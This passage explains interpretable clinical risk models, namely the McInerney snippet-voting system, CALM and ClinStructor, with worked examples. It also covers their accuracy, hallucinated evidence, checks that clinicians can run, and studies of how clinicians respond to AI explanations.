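Both language models are old. Flan-T5-XXL, which generates the snippets and also generated the answers in CHiLL, dates from 2022. ClinicalBERT, which scores the snippets, dates from 2019 and has about a hundredth as many parameters. A current model would probably generate better snippets, but the system would combine the votes in the same way.

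### From notes to snippets

Flan-T5 answers a set of queries about one note at a time. The queries are the three diagnoses and a list of risk factors from a clinician on the team, such as "a low ejection fraction", "trouble swallowing" and "night sweats". For each query, the first prompt is a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the patient at risk of pulmonary edema?" A second prompt, used only after a "yes", asks for the evidence, and the reply becomes a snippet. Every snippet counts towards all three diagnoses, whichever query produced it.

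The two-step prompting comes from Ahsan and colleagues, who used it to stop their models from giving evidence for conditions the patients didn't have. When they added worked examples to a single prompt instead, the model still found evidence for almost every absent condition. In one case, it cited a feeding tube that it said could "be pulled out of the body and into the brain".

This procedure limits which evidence the system can use. Each note yields at most one snippet per query, so a note that mentions both swollen legs and breathlessness at night may lose one of them. More importantly, the prompts ask only for evidence that a condition is present or likely. A report of clear lungs should produce a "no" to "Does the patient have pulmonary edema?", and the system then discards it. The system keeps evidence against a diagnosis only when it is part of a snippet about something else.

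Ahsan and colleagues describe a patient with suspected demyelination, a loss of the insulation around nerves. The study's radiologist preferred the results of a simple method that ranks sentences from the notes, because they included pathology findings that pointed to a brain tumour instead.

### From snippets to a risk

ClinicalBERT converts each snippet into an embedding, f(eⱼ). Its input also includes the query that produced the snippet and the age of the note in days, so the same words can get a different vote if they come from an older note. Each diagnosis i has an embedding of its own, wᵢ, which the model learns in training. The vote of snippet j on diagnosis i is

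vᵢⱼ = wᵢ · f(eⱼ)

and the predicted risk is

pᵢ = σ( bᵢ + (vᵢ₁ + vᵢ₂ + … + vᵢE) / E )

where E is the number of snippets. The starting value bᵢ is the log odds of the base rate. The researchers set it directly instead of letting the model learn it.

Suppose the invented patient's three snippets all pass, with votes of +2, +1 and −1 on pulmonary edema. The votes average 0.67. Adding that to −1.39, the log odds of the 20% base rate, gives −0.72, a risk of 33%.

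| Snippet | Vote | Risk from this snippet alone | Risk without this snippet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ejection fraction 25% | +2 | 65% | 20% |
| New leg swelling | +1 | 40% | 29% |
| Lungs clear on X-ray | −1 | 8% | 53% |

The clinicians who tested the system saw one snippet at a time, together with the risk the model would predict from that snippet alone. McInerney and colleagues call this percentage the "vote", but the model averages the corresponding log-odds. The ejection fraction would appear with a risk of 65%, but it supplies only a third of the average, and deleting it lowers the risk only from 33% to 20%. As with relevance weighting, the effect of deleting a snippet depends on how far it is from the average, so deleting the clear X-ray changes the risk more, although its vote is half the size.

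### What averaging does to the votes

Additive models usually sum their terms, but McInerney and colleagues found that averaging worked better because the number of snippets per patient varies from a few to hundreds. With a sum, ten weak snippets with votes of +0.3 each would raise a 20% risk to 83%, so a long record could make a patient look very ill.

Averaging has its own side effects. If the invented patient's notes also produced seven neutral snippets with votes of 0, the average would fall to 0.2 and her risk to 23%, although nothing about her heart or lungs had changed. Adding a snippet that weakly favours the diagnosis, with a vote of +0.3, to the original three would lower her risk from 33% to 31%, even though the screen would show that snippet with a risk of 25%, above the base rate. If staff had copied the ejection fraction into two more notes, the three identical snippets would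 raise her risk to 45%. The clinicians in the study noticed 21 near-duplicates, which the researchers left out of the usefulness results.

Averaging also helps explain why the system's votes are so large. If only one of a record's 100 snippets matters, that snippet would need a vote of about 139 to raise the risk from 20% to 50%. The paper's chart of votes runs from about −50 to 125. A vote of just 10 would appear on the screen as a risk above 99.9%. McInerney and colleagues noticed that the votes seemed inflated and suggest that strong evidence may be compensating for the many snippets that contribute little. They told the clinicians to judge mainly whether a vote pointed in the right direction.

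Because the starting value, b, is fixed at the base rate, correcting for an unrepresentative sample is simple. HACHI's models also need such a correction. The researchers trained on a sample that kept only a fifth of the patients with none of the three diagnoses, then reset b to the natural rate. At a hospital where only 5% of patients have pulmonary edema, b would be −2.94, and the invented patient's votes would give a risk of 9% instead of 33%. This works only if the evidence carries the same weight at the new hospital, which the hospital would have to test.

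### Which snippets the doctor sees first

A doctor can't read hundreds of snippets, so the system ranks them by their average squared vote:

scoreⱼ = (v₁ⱼ² + v₂ⱼ² + … + v_Qⱼ²) / Q

where Q is the number of diagnoses, here three. Squaring puts strong evidence against a diagnosis as high as strong evidence for it. It also favours snippets that matter a lot to one diagnosis. A snippet with votes of +3, 0 and 0 scores 3, while one with three votes of +1 scores 1.

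The score covers all three diagnoses, so a doctor who suspects pulmonary edema may first see a snippet about cancer. Ranking by size also puts the most exaggerated votes first, which the researchers mention as another possible reason the votes they saw looked inflated.

The clinicians in the study could view at most ten snippets per patient. The model stayed accurate only if it averaged over at least about 20, so the visible snippets were not enough to reproduce the risk. To let a doctor recalculate it, a display would have to list every snippet's vote, or at least give the number and total of the votes not shown.

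### Training labels from later notes

The researchers needed to know which patients went on to receive each diagnosis, and when. Hospitals assign diagnosis codes at the end of a stay, so the codes don't show when doctors became certain. They therefore split each patient's record at a random point, took the snippets from the earlier notes, and used Flan-T5 to extract the diagnoses from the later ones.

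Each note went through three prompts to prevent leakage from notes that already state the diagnosis. The first asked whether the note contained a confident diagnosis, the second asked what it was, and the third turned the reply into a list of terms. Software then matched the terms to pneumonia, pulmonary edema or cancer.

With an early version of the third prompt, the model sometimes listed pneumonia when the note had ruled it out. The researchers found this by reading examples and fixed it by allowing the model to answer "none". They also deleted admitting diagnoses from the notes because these often turn out to be wrong.

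Clinicians then checked 62 of the final labels and judged about 80% or more to be correct for each diagnosis. They agreed well with each other, with a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But they checked only the diagnoses that Flan-T5 had found. If Flan-T5 missed a diagnosis, the model learned from that patient as a negative case. Flan-T5 also wrote the evidence, so if it misread the same phrase as pulmonary edema in an early note and a later one, the mistake would count as a correct prediction.

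### Adding votes cost little accuracy, but condensing the notes cost more

The researchers trained the additive model once on Flan-T5's snippets and once on up to 1,000 raw sentences from the notes, with each sentence getting its own vote. For comparison, they trained two black-box models, ClinicalBERT and Clinical Longformer, the second of which can take in longer texts.

| Input and model | AUROC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
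|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full notes, ClinicalBERT | 0.756 | 0.656 | 0.168 | 0.268 |
| Full notes, Longformer | 0.796 | 0.555 | 0.288 | 0.379 |
| Full notes, additive model | 0.795 | 0.565 | 0.205 | 0.301 |
| Snippets, ClinicalBERT | 0.740 | 0.516 | 0.227 | 0.315 |
| Snippets, additive model | 0.733 | 0.536 | 0.150 | 0.234 |

On the full notes, the additive model ranked patients as well as the best black box, but its F1 was clearly lower because it found fewer of the patients with each diagnosis. It would find more with a lower threshold. However, Longformer found 29% of the cases and the additive model found 21%, at almost the same precision, so Longformer may also be better at identifying the patients at highest risk. Such a difference can easily have little effect on AUROC.

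Replacing the notes with snippets lowered the additive model's AUROC by 0.062, while the black box was only 0.007 better than the additive model on the snippets. Most of this design's loss in performance therefore came from what Flan-T5 left out. *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026) similarly found that simple models using only extracted evidence variables did worse than language models that also had the context in the evidence and the report.

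Condensed input looks better in research on answering questions from patient records. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) found that models did better with only the most relevant content than with full notes, except on questions about how a patient's condition developed, where full notes were better. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) also found that retrieval generally beat supplying more of the history. But in question answering, the question guides retrieval. A risk model may depend on many weak clues that nobody thought to query, and condensing the record is likely to lose them.

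McInerney and colleagues also argue that their design is more flexible than logistic regression on inferred features and more faithful than relevance weighting, but they tested neither alternative. They explain that clinicians' reviews took too long to include more models, which is a fair reason for not comparing usefulness. However, they could have compared AUROC without clinicians. We therefore don't know how the accuracy of the three readable designs compares on the same patients.

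### How useful the clinicians found the snippets

Four clinicians reviewed the records of 24 patients. For each patient, they spent about three minutes on the notes and estimated how likely each diagnosis was, then rated at least two snippets and could ask for more. The study compared the full system with two reduced versions. One used Flan-T5's snippets but ranked them by the model's confidence in the text it generated, and the other used votes to rank raw sentences.

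| Share rated useful or very useful | Snippets ranked by confidence | Sentences ranked by votes | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician 1 | 5.0% | 7.1% | 30.8% |
| Clinician 2 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 35.7% |
| Clinician 3 | 23.1% | 35.3% | 42.9% |
| Clinician 4 | 18.8% | 20.0% | 41.7% |
| Average | 24.2% | 25.6% | 37.8% |

Three of the four clinicians rated the full system highest, and the other rated it lowest. Overall, they judged 20 of 53 snippets useful for the full system, 10 of 55 for confidence ranking and 13 of 56 for raw sentences. The lead over raw sentences could be due to chance, especially since several snippets often came from the same patient. The lead over confidence ranking is more convincing and suggests that votes are a better way than confidence to choose what a doctor sees. However, more than 60% of the full system's top-ranked snippets were not useful.

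The raw sentences gave better predictions but may have been less useful to read. The radiologists in Ahsan and colleagues' study also preferred rewritten evidence, because sentences taken from badly formatted notes often included irrelevant text. In one case, a single line about a patient's strokes and aneurysms appeared among vaccination records, allergies and headings.

The clinicians had not noticed some of the useful snippets during their own reading. Most of the useful evidence came from the direct queries about the three diagnoses, and the risk-factor queries added little.

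### Hallucinated snippets

Flan-T5 produced 108 snippets for these reviews, 42 of them reworded rather than copied from the notes. A clinician compared those 42 with their source notes and found three hallucinations and two partial hallucinations.

| Snippet | What the note contained | Original rating |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has a bleeding colon lesion | A lesion the patient no longer had | Useful |
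| The patient has a history of heart failure | Only a coronary bypass operation | Useful |
| The patient had a brain tumor removed | A pituitary growth, which doctors don't usually call a brain tumour | Useful |
| The patient has a mass in her breast | A mass in the heading but not in the text | Weakly correlated |
| The patient has a history of sepsis | "R/O", meaning that doctors wanted to rule sepsis out | Weakly correlated |

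The clinicians did not spot the problem when they read the snippets. They rated three of the five useful and believed they had already seen four of them in the record. McInerney and colleagues suspect that some of these statements had been true of the patient at another time. A doctor's sense of having already read a snippet is therefore a poor check on it.

Four of the five cases came from the full system, where ranking by votes may have favoured them, though five cases are too few to be sure. A plain statement such as "The patient has a history of heart failure" is likely to get a large vote whether or not it is true, while an ambiguous note gives ClinicalBERT less information.

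Ahsan and colleagues found more troubling fabrications. For a patient with suspected demyelination, Flan-T5 listed numbness and tingling in the arms and legs, which are typical signs of the condition but appeared nowhere in the notes. But both of their models assigned lower probabilities to fabricated text, and this confidence score separated fabricated from genuine evidence with an AUROC above 0.9. A system could use this score to remove doubtful snippets and then rank the rest by votes.

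However, withholding doubtful output can also reduce the number of correct answers. In *Trustworthy Agents for Electronic Health Records through Confidence Estimation*, Song, Jeong and Sung (2025) used structured MIMIC-III data to test an agent that declines to answer when its confidence is low. The agent answered 62% of all questions correctly when it attempted every one. When the researchers required at least 70% of the answers it gave to be right, it answered 44% of all questions correctly, and when they required 90%, it answered only 3% correctly.

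Another solution is to allow only exact quotations. *EviDx* (2026) describes a set of diagnostic cases in which every piece of evidence must appear word for word in the original text. Physicians who audited 100 of the cases found no major evidence missing from any of them. A quotation would have kept the "R/O" in front of "sepsis" visible to the doctor. Quoting would not have helped with the breast mass, because the heading did mention one.

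### Did the evidence change anyone's mind?

After viewing the snippets, the clinicians could revise their estimates. They did so in seven cases according to the paper's text and table, but five according to the table's caption. Only two of the seven revisions came from the full system, while three came from the raw sentences and two from the snippets ranked by confidence.

In two cases, both from the confidence-ranked version, a clinician raised the likelihood of a diagnosis that later notes confirmed. In one, the snippet described an irregular heartbeat on a heart tracing and ended, "The patient is at risk of pulmonary edema." The clinician changed pulmonary edema from unlikely to somewhat likely. Flan-T5 almost certainly added the sentence about risk, because a report on a tracing describes the heartbeat rather than predicting pulmonary edema. A snippet can therefore include a prediction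 as well as a finding, and its vote then partly reflects the black box that generated it. CHiLL had the same problem with questions that restated the outcome.

Clinicians using the full system changed two estimates, and neither change matched a diagnosis in the labels. One clinician raised the likelihood of pneumonia from somewhat to very likely after a snippet reported pneumonia on a chest X-ray. Another raised the likelihood of cancer from unlikely to very likely after a snippet mentioned chronic lymphocytic leukaemia in the patient's history. McInerney and colleagues conclude that the evidence may help doctors catch more diagnoses but also cause more false alarms. But leukaemia is a cancer, so the second clinician had good reason to change the estimate even though it did not match the labels.

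These two snippets also stated the diagnosis outright, so they helped the clinicians find something already on record. That saves time and may prevent an error, but it is easier than recognising a disease before anyone has named it. The study has no clear example of the full system recognising a disease that early.

### Why a snippet got its vote

To find out why "new leg swelling" got +1, a user can only change the wording and see how the vote changes. If "swollen ankles since Monday" got −0.5, the model would be responding to something other than the swelling.

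The model also can't combine findings from different snippets. Suppose one note mentions the swelling and another records that the patient started amlodipine the week before. A doctor would suspect the drug and take the swelling less seriously. The model scores the swelling without considering the drug, so the vote for the swelling stays at +1. If both facts were in one snippet, ClinicalBERT could account for the connection. Whether the system can use an interaction therefore depends on how Flan-T5 divided the evidence. CALM, the subject of the next section, can add terms for pairs of texts.

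The system also simplifies by giving each piece of evidence an equal share in the average. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) points out that symptoms, risk factors, negative findings and laboratory results play different roles in a diagnosis. A single decisive test can settle a diagnosis that twenty risk factors leave uncertain, but in this system it can outweigh them only if its vote is very large.

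### Evidence that retrieval misses

A snippet that the system never retrieves cannot contribute to the predicted risk, and nothing on the screen shows that it is missing. Ahsan and colleagues estimated how often language models miss such evidence. Radiologists marked 200 notes from 20 patients as containing evidence for a later diagnosis. Flan-T5 identified only 70% of these notes as containing evidence, and Mistral-Instruct, the other model they tested, identified 58%.

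Newer models still leave out many relevant facts. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) wrote software that generates questions a doctor might ask when admitting a patient, and had physicians check them. The test has 508 questions about Stanford patients, who had a median of 400 notes each. Nine models found between 28% and 78% of the facts in the reference answers, depending on the model and the search method. The best was Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

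Hallucination was rare by comparison, with 99.2% of the facts in a sample of 50 answers faithful to the record. Part of the shortfall in facts found also comes from strict scoring, because a question can have several good answers. When the researchers accepted any valid answer on a subset of the questions, the share of facts found rose by 12 percentage points. Omissions still remained, and were more common when the answer depended on several hospital visits.

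In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked about a patient's history of pancreatitis. It listed two episodes linked to alcohol but left out two later admissions that counted against the diagnosis because lipase, a blood marker of pancreatitis, was normal. The answer contained no false statement, but it made another attack look more likely than the whole record did.

Models do better on narrower questions. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B answered 95.3% of 1,664 questions about patients correctly. But in 38 pairs of equivalent questions, it got one wording right and the other wrong. A retrieval system that depends on an initial "yes" or "no" could likewise lose a snippet because of how the question is worded.

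### Checks a clinician can run

The first check, as with relevance weighting, is to read the source note for every snippet that might affect a decision. Here the clinician also has to confirm that the finding is in the note at all. Ahsan and colleagues' software highlighted sentences similar to each snippet, which saved time when it worked but missed many relevant sentences. If no highlighted sentence supports the snippet, the clinician has to read the whole note. If clinicians don't check routinely, errors can easily get into the patient's record. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of 16 clinics in Kenya, reviewers found harmful recommendations from the system in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and 67 of them ended up in the final records.

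The source note may contain text written by a language model. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, had one model add an unsupported possible diagnosis to a patient's notes and another summarise the record. The summary repeated the diagnosis in 25% of cases when it was related to the patient's main condition and in 16% when it was not, almost always describing it as a possibility. A clinician who finds a surprising diagnosis in a note should therefore look for the test or examination that supports it.

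Next, the clinician can judge the direction of each vote, preferably before seeing it. "Ejection fraction 25%" should raise the risk of pulmonary edema, and "lungs clear on X-ray" should lower it. If a direction looks wrong, a technical colleague can reword the snippet, or change its date or query label, and score it again. The size of a vote is harder to judge, and the percentage next to a snippet doesn't show how much it matters to this patient. To measure that, the colleague can delete the snippet and any copies, then recalculate the average from all the remaining votes.

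The last check is to search the record for evidence that the system missed. For pulmonary edema, the clinician could search for "ejection fraction", "swelling" and "X-ray", and read some of the notes for which the first prompt returned "no". Findings against the diagnosis deserve the most attention, because the prompts don't cover them. If Flan-T5 misses 30% of relevant notes, a finding that appears in only one note has a 30% chance of being lost. Copies of the finding in other notes lower that chance less than a reader might expect, because the model is likely to make the same mistake on the same wording.

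When the clinician finds something missing, the colleague can add it as a snippet for the model to score. If the invented patient's clear X-ray had been left out, the screen would have shown a risk of 53%, with two accurate snippets and a sensible vote for each. Adding the X-ray would lower the risk to 33%.

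## Adding up risk from sections of a note: CALM

In the 2024 system, a finding that the language model fails to retrieve has no effect on the prediction. *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) describes CALM, short for "classification with additive large language models", which has no retrieval step. CALM divides a note into parts, such as its sections, and scores every part.

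### One score for each section

A single language model converts each part separately into an embedding, and a small scoring layer turns the embedding into an amount of log odds. Each section has its own scoring layer, so "heart failure" can raise the risk more under medical history than under family history. If rᵢ is the score of part i and M is the number of parts, the predicted risk is

p = σ( b + (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M) / M )

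The model learns the starting value b in training. Suppose a hospital has trained CALM to predict pulmonary edema from four sections, and b is −1.39.

| Section | Text | Score | Contribution (score ÷ 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical history | Ejection fraction 25% | +2.4 | +0.6 |
| Present illness | Short of breath, new leg swelling | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| Imaging | Lungs clear on X-ray | −1.6 | −0.4 |
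| Allergies | Penicillin | +0.4 | +0.1 |

The contributions add up to 0.7, which brings the invented patient's log odds to −0.69 and her risk to 33%. The clear X-ray contributes to her estimated risk, although the 2024 system's prompts would probably have discarded it. Every patient's score also has the same number of parts, so a long record doesn't dilute strong evidence.

Hospital notes often have headings, but dividing the notes into sections still takes some care. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) divided 300,720 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV into 16 sections. De-identification had removed words from some headings, so "Discharge ____" could introduce the patient's condition or their destination. The researchers used the usual order of the sections to decide most of these cases and settled 5,461 by hand. Mislabeling a section would matter in CALM, because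 its text would go to the wrong scoring layer.

### ClinStructor: questions and answers as parts

The parts can also be answers to questions, an approach the same researchers had used in an earlier system. In *ClinStructor*, K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025) had a language model propose 20 questions from each of 1,000 admission notes and rate how much each question would help predict death. They merged questions that had the same wording or the same short label, added up their ratings and kept the 50 with the highest totals. The language model then answered these questions from each patient's note, writing "N/A" when the note had no answer.

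CHiLL asks yes-or-no questions, while ClinStructor asks open ones, such as "What type of respiratory support is the patient currently receiving?" In the original ClinStructor, a black-box model predicted death from all the answers together, so a clinician could see which facts went in but not how the model used them. K and colleagues suggested scoring each answer separately, which CALM does.

Like CHiLL, CALM loses any fact that its questions don't cover. Replacing full notes with answers lowered the black box's best AUROC from 0.882 to 0.869 with Qwen models and from 0.889 to 0.860 with Llama models. Between 40% and 50% of the answers were "N/A". CALM scores these answers too, and they may be informative. For example, doctors tend to order a lactate test for patients who look very ill, so a missing result could lower the predicted risk.

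### Accuracy on three datasets

K and colleagues tested CALM on three sets of notes from intensive-care patients. Two contain the same MIMIC-III admission notes, divided into eight sections in one set and converted into 50 answers in the other, and the task is to predict death in hospital. The third, the Long Clinical Document (LCD) benchmark, has MIMIC-IV discharge notes in 22 sections, and the task is to predict death within 30 days of leaving hospital. The researchers fine-tuned seven open language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, both as black boxes and as CALM. They ran only four on LCD because of the length of its notes. These are the averages across models:

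| Dataset | Deaths in test set | AUC-PR, black box | AUC-PR, CALM | AUROC, black box | AUROC, CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight sections | 10.4% | 0.505 | 0.473 | 0.865 | 0.854 |
| 50 answers | 10.4% | 0.456 | 0.437 | 0.853 | 0.836 |
| LCD, 22 sections | 3.4% | 0.256 | 0.264 | 0.868 | 0.862 |

CALM's AUC-PR was about 0.03 lower than the black boxes' on the eight sections and 0.02 lower on the answers, and roughly matched theirs on LCD. Converting the notes into answers lowered the black boxes' AUC-PR by 0.05, which is more than the drop from adding up scores on either version of the notes. In the 2024 system, condensing the notes also reduced performance more than the additive design did.

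These figures don't show whether the predicted risks are right. The researchers trained on equal numbers of patients who died and survived, and they report no measure of calibration. By the correction described for HACHI, a displayed risk of 50% would correspond to a real risk of about 10% where 10.4% of patients die. The admission notes are also extracts from discharge summaries, so doctors wrote them when they knew how the stay had ended.

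### Adding pairs, or imitating a black box

Plain CALM can't connect findings in different sections, such as leg swelling under present illness and amlodipine under medications. CALM², the pairwise version, adds a score for every pair of sections:

log odds = (1 − β) × average section score + β × average pair score

To score a pair of sections, the model shrinks each section's embedding to 8 or 16 numbers, multiplies the two lists number by number and applies weights specific to that pair. The researchers set β, the share given to pairs, at 0.1 or 0.5. A person could inspect the 28 pairs that eight sections make, but 50 answers make 1,225 pairs.

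K and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that the pairs improve performance. On the eight-section notes, they tried four pairwise settings with each of five language models, and 10 of the 20 runs beat plain CALM. The average AUC-PR was 0.476 with pairs and 0.475 without. For Phi-3.5-mini, no pairwise setting beat plain CALM.

CALM-Distill, the imitating version, is more convincing. It has the same additive structure as CALM, but it learns partly from the predictions of a fine-tuned black box:

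training loss = (1 − α) × error against the outcomes + α × gap from the black box's probabilities

CALM-Distill trains the additive model using the black box's risk estimates as well as the recorded outcomes. If a patient survived, the hospital record shows only the survival, but a black-box estimate of 40% can also teach the model that the patient was at considerable risk. CALM-Distill beat plain CALM in 14 of 15 runs. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the eight sections, AUC-PR was 0.496 for CALM, 0.504 for the best pairwise setting, up to 0.517 for CALM-Distill and 0.532 for the black box.

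Although CALM-Distill is trained to imitate a black box, its scores are not a post-hoc explanation, because the clinician gets the additive model's own risk and the scores add up to it exactly. LIME also fits a simple model to a black box, but the clinician still gets the black box's risk. CALM-Distill's scores may not match how the black box reached its predictions, but the hospital no longer uses the black box.

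### "Room air" and the allergies section

In plain CALM, an answer's score doesn't depend on the rest of the record, so K and colleagues could plot the scores of common answers. Risk rose with age, and "unresponsive" scored higher than "awake and alert". "Room air" and "Room air (RA)" got different scores, although both mean the patient is breathing without extra oxygen.

A clinician should first ask whether the difference between two wordings' scores is big enough to matter. The plots show scores before the division by 50, so a gap of 1 would move a 20% risk only to 20.3%. Rarer wordings may have larger gaps, which a plot of common answers won't show. The clinician should then ask whether the wording stands for something else, such as which ward the patient was on. If staff on a ward with healthier patients usually write "RA", the abbreviation would predict survival there and mislead at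 a hospital where everyone uses it.

Admission for abdominal pain also scored higher than admission for vomiting blood or for seizures. As with asthma in the pneumonia data, the team should check whether patients with the more alarming problems got intensive treatment sooner.

In the eight-section notes, allergies ranked among the most influential sections, alongside present illness, although a penicillin allergy is unlikely to cause a death in intensive care. A high rank may not mean that a section helps distinguish between patients, because K and colleagues measured influence by the average size of a section's score, ignoring the sign. If the allergies section scored −1 for every patient, its influence would be 1, but it would not help tell any two patients apart. The model could move that constant into b without changing any prediction.

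The clinician should therefore ask how much the allergy scores vary between patients. If they vary a lot, the team can read the texts with the highest and lowest scores. A long list of drug allergies might reflect years of illness, for example. Blank sections are less likely to explain the variation, since Schwethelm and colleagues found text under allergies in 98.6% of their MIMIC-IV summaries. However, CALM's admission notes come from the older MIMIC-III.

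Labels can mislead too. For both patients whom K and colleagues present in detail, "substance use" lowered the predicted risk, possibly because the patient didn't smoke or drink. The label gives only the topic of the question, so a display needs to show the answer beside its score.

### What a single score hides

Suppose the invented patient's present-illness section also mentions that she started amlodipine last week. The language model processes the whole section at once, so it can give the swelling less weight because of the drug. But the clinician sees +1.6 for the entire section and can't tell which sentence produced it or whether the amlodipine affected it.

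Smaller parts are more specific but can overlap. CALM's 50 questions include separate ones about heart failure, coronary artery disease, past heart attacks, chronic heart conditions and ejection fraction. A clinician should add the scores for these questions together, as with the overlapping counts of hospital stays in the readmission model.

Larger parts hide more. Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (2025), in *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*, divide the risk of death only between vital signs and notes. One network makes a prediction from 48 hours of measurements, another makes one from the notes of those two days, and a logistic regression combines them:

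log odds = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂

Here z₁ and z₂ are the two networks' log odds, rescaled so that an average patient is near zero. The rescaling avoids the problem with CALM's influence ranking, because a constant score would contribute nothing. The display shows each source's share of the total influence on the prediction, and the median share for notes was 37%.

The combined AUROC was 0.891, compared with 0.876 for notes alone and 0.855 for vital signs alone. The split also identifies patients who need a closer look. The two networks gave opposing results for 16% of patients, and 28% of them died, compared with 11% overall. But the invented patient's ejection fraction, swelling and X-ray are all in her notes, so her clinician would get one number for all three. Bakumenko and colleagues use Integrated Gradients, a post-hoc method, to look inside either network.

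CALM's designers also acknowledge that it "does not provide any mechanism to modify or correct" the model's behaviour. Some repairs look possible because the scores are separate. A hospital could give every patient the average allergies score, much as GAM Changer's users flattened the asthma curve. It could also give "Room air (RA)" the same score as "Room air". But free-text sections rarely repeat word for word, so they have no fixed list of answers whose scores a hospital could edit.

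Retraining with varied wording might help more. In *RetiJev*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for models that answer questions about eye patients. They added reworded notes to the training data, kept the answers the same, and trained the models to respond consistently to both versions.

### Check 1: reword a section

A technical colleague can rewrite one section without changing its meaning and score the new version. In plain CALM, every other score stays the same, so any change in the risk comes from the new wording. If a rewrite of the invented patient's medical history lowered its score from 2.4 to 0.8, her risk would fall from 33% to 25% even though nothing about her heart had changed. Several rewrites are better than one because they show how much the score normally varies.

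Language models of CALM's size are often sensitive to wording. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) reworded 200 medical exam questions in up to ten ways each and tested 16 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model and question set, 7% to 17% of the rewordings changed the answer. For 15% to 37% of questions, at least one rewording turned a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. Rephrasing the question and replacing clinical terms with everyday language had the largest effect. Expanding or shortening abbreviations generally had less, so the two versions of "room air" may be a mild example of this sensitivity.

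Average accuracy can hide this problem. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), rewording changed 8% to 23% of the answers from four pathology systems but had no detectable effect on their accuracy. The team should therefore compare each patient's scores before and after, rather than the AUROC.

The test is fair only if both versions mean the same thing. Text-similarity software can rate "has chest pain" and "denies chest pain" as close. Alkaeed and colleagues instead used models that test whether each version implies the other, then had two language models and a clinician review the versions.

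Rewriting a whole note with a language model is especially risky. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, found that Llama 3.1 kept only 31% of the facts in notes longer than 2,000 words. Rewriting in pieces of about 150 words raised this to 79%, but the share of statements in the rewrite that the original note supported fell from 90% to 87%. A risk score could therefore change correctly because the rewrite lost a fact, so a clinician should compare the two texts before interpreting the change.

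### Check 2: blank a section

A clinician can also empty a section and recalculate the risk. A blank section doesn't necessarily score zero, though, because the model may treat the blank as evidence. In *ISeeU2* (2020), a network that predicted intensive-care deaths from nursing notes treated the padding added to short notes as a sign of survival. Patients who died had longer notes, so the network had apparently learned to use note length.

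Trying more than one replacement is therefore better, such as a blank, "nothing recorded" and an ordinary patient's text. If replacing "Penicillin" with "No known allergies" barely changes the risk, the allergies section matters little for this patient, whatever its overall rank. The colleague can look for the deciding sentence by deleting the section's sentences one at a time and rescoring the section. As in other deletion tests, the results can mislead when sentences repeat or depend on each other, but the colleague has only one section to search.

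### Check 3: plot the scores of common answers

For the question version, the team can list the common answers to each question, with each answer's score and patient count. Clinicians should look for answers that mean the same but score differently, and for scores that rank answers in an implausible order.

When CALM scores whole sections, checking how it treats a detail such as age requires edited copies of the notes. Van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021) developed this kind of test in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, using MIMIC-III admission notes. They changed only the stated age in 9,829 test notes and compared the predicted risks of death. One model, BioBERT, hardly responded to age until patients were over 90, while another, CORe, closely followed the pattern in the training data. Their AUROCs, 0.826 and 0.840, gave little hint of this difference. With CALM's question version, a plot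 of the age answers would show how the model treats age without edited notes.

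## What clinicians do when they are shown explanations

Checking an explanation by redoing an additive model's sum or deleting a sentence from the input takes time and often a technical colleague's help. In everyday use, a clinician sees a predicted risk, perhaps with an explanation, and decides how far to believe them. Experiments have measured whether clinicians like the explanations they are shown, whether explanations make them trust the model, whether their decisions improve when the model is right, and whether they notice when the model is wrong.

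Clinicians' overall accuracy can improve even as they catch fewer of a model's errors. Suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 patients. Without explanations, clinicians accept 80 of the 90 right answers and correct 5 of the 10 wrong ones, so they are right about 85 patients. With explanations, they accept 85 right answers but correct only 2 wrong ones, so they are right about 87. Their accuracy has risen by two percentage points, but they now accept eight of the model's wrong answers instead of five.

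### A biased model and its heat maps

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a faulty model. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were. For some cases, they also saw an AI model's ratings. Random assignment gave 226 clinicians these ratings with explanations and 231 the ratings alone, according to The Hospitalist.

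The explanations were heat maps, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on most. Three of the cases came with ratings from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One of these models rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over, and its heat map highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that the clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. The other figures come from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* and the trade publication Healthcare Dive.

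| Model | Change in accuracy, rating alone | Change in accuracy, rating and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | About −9 points |

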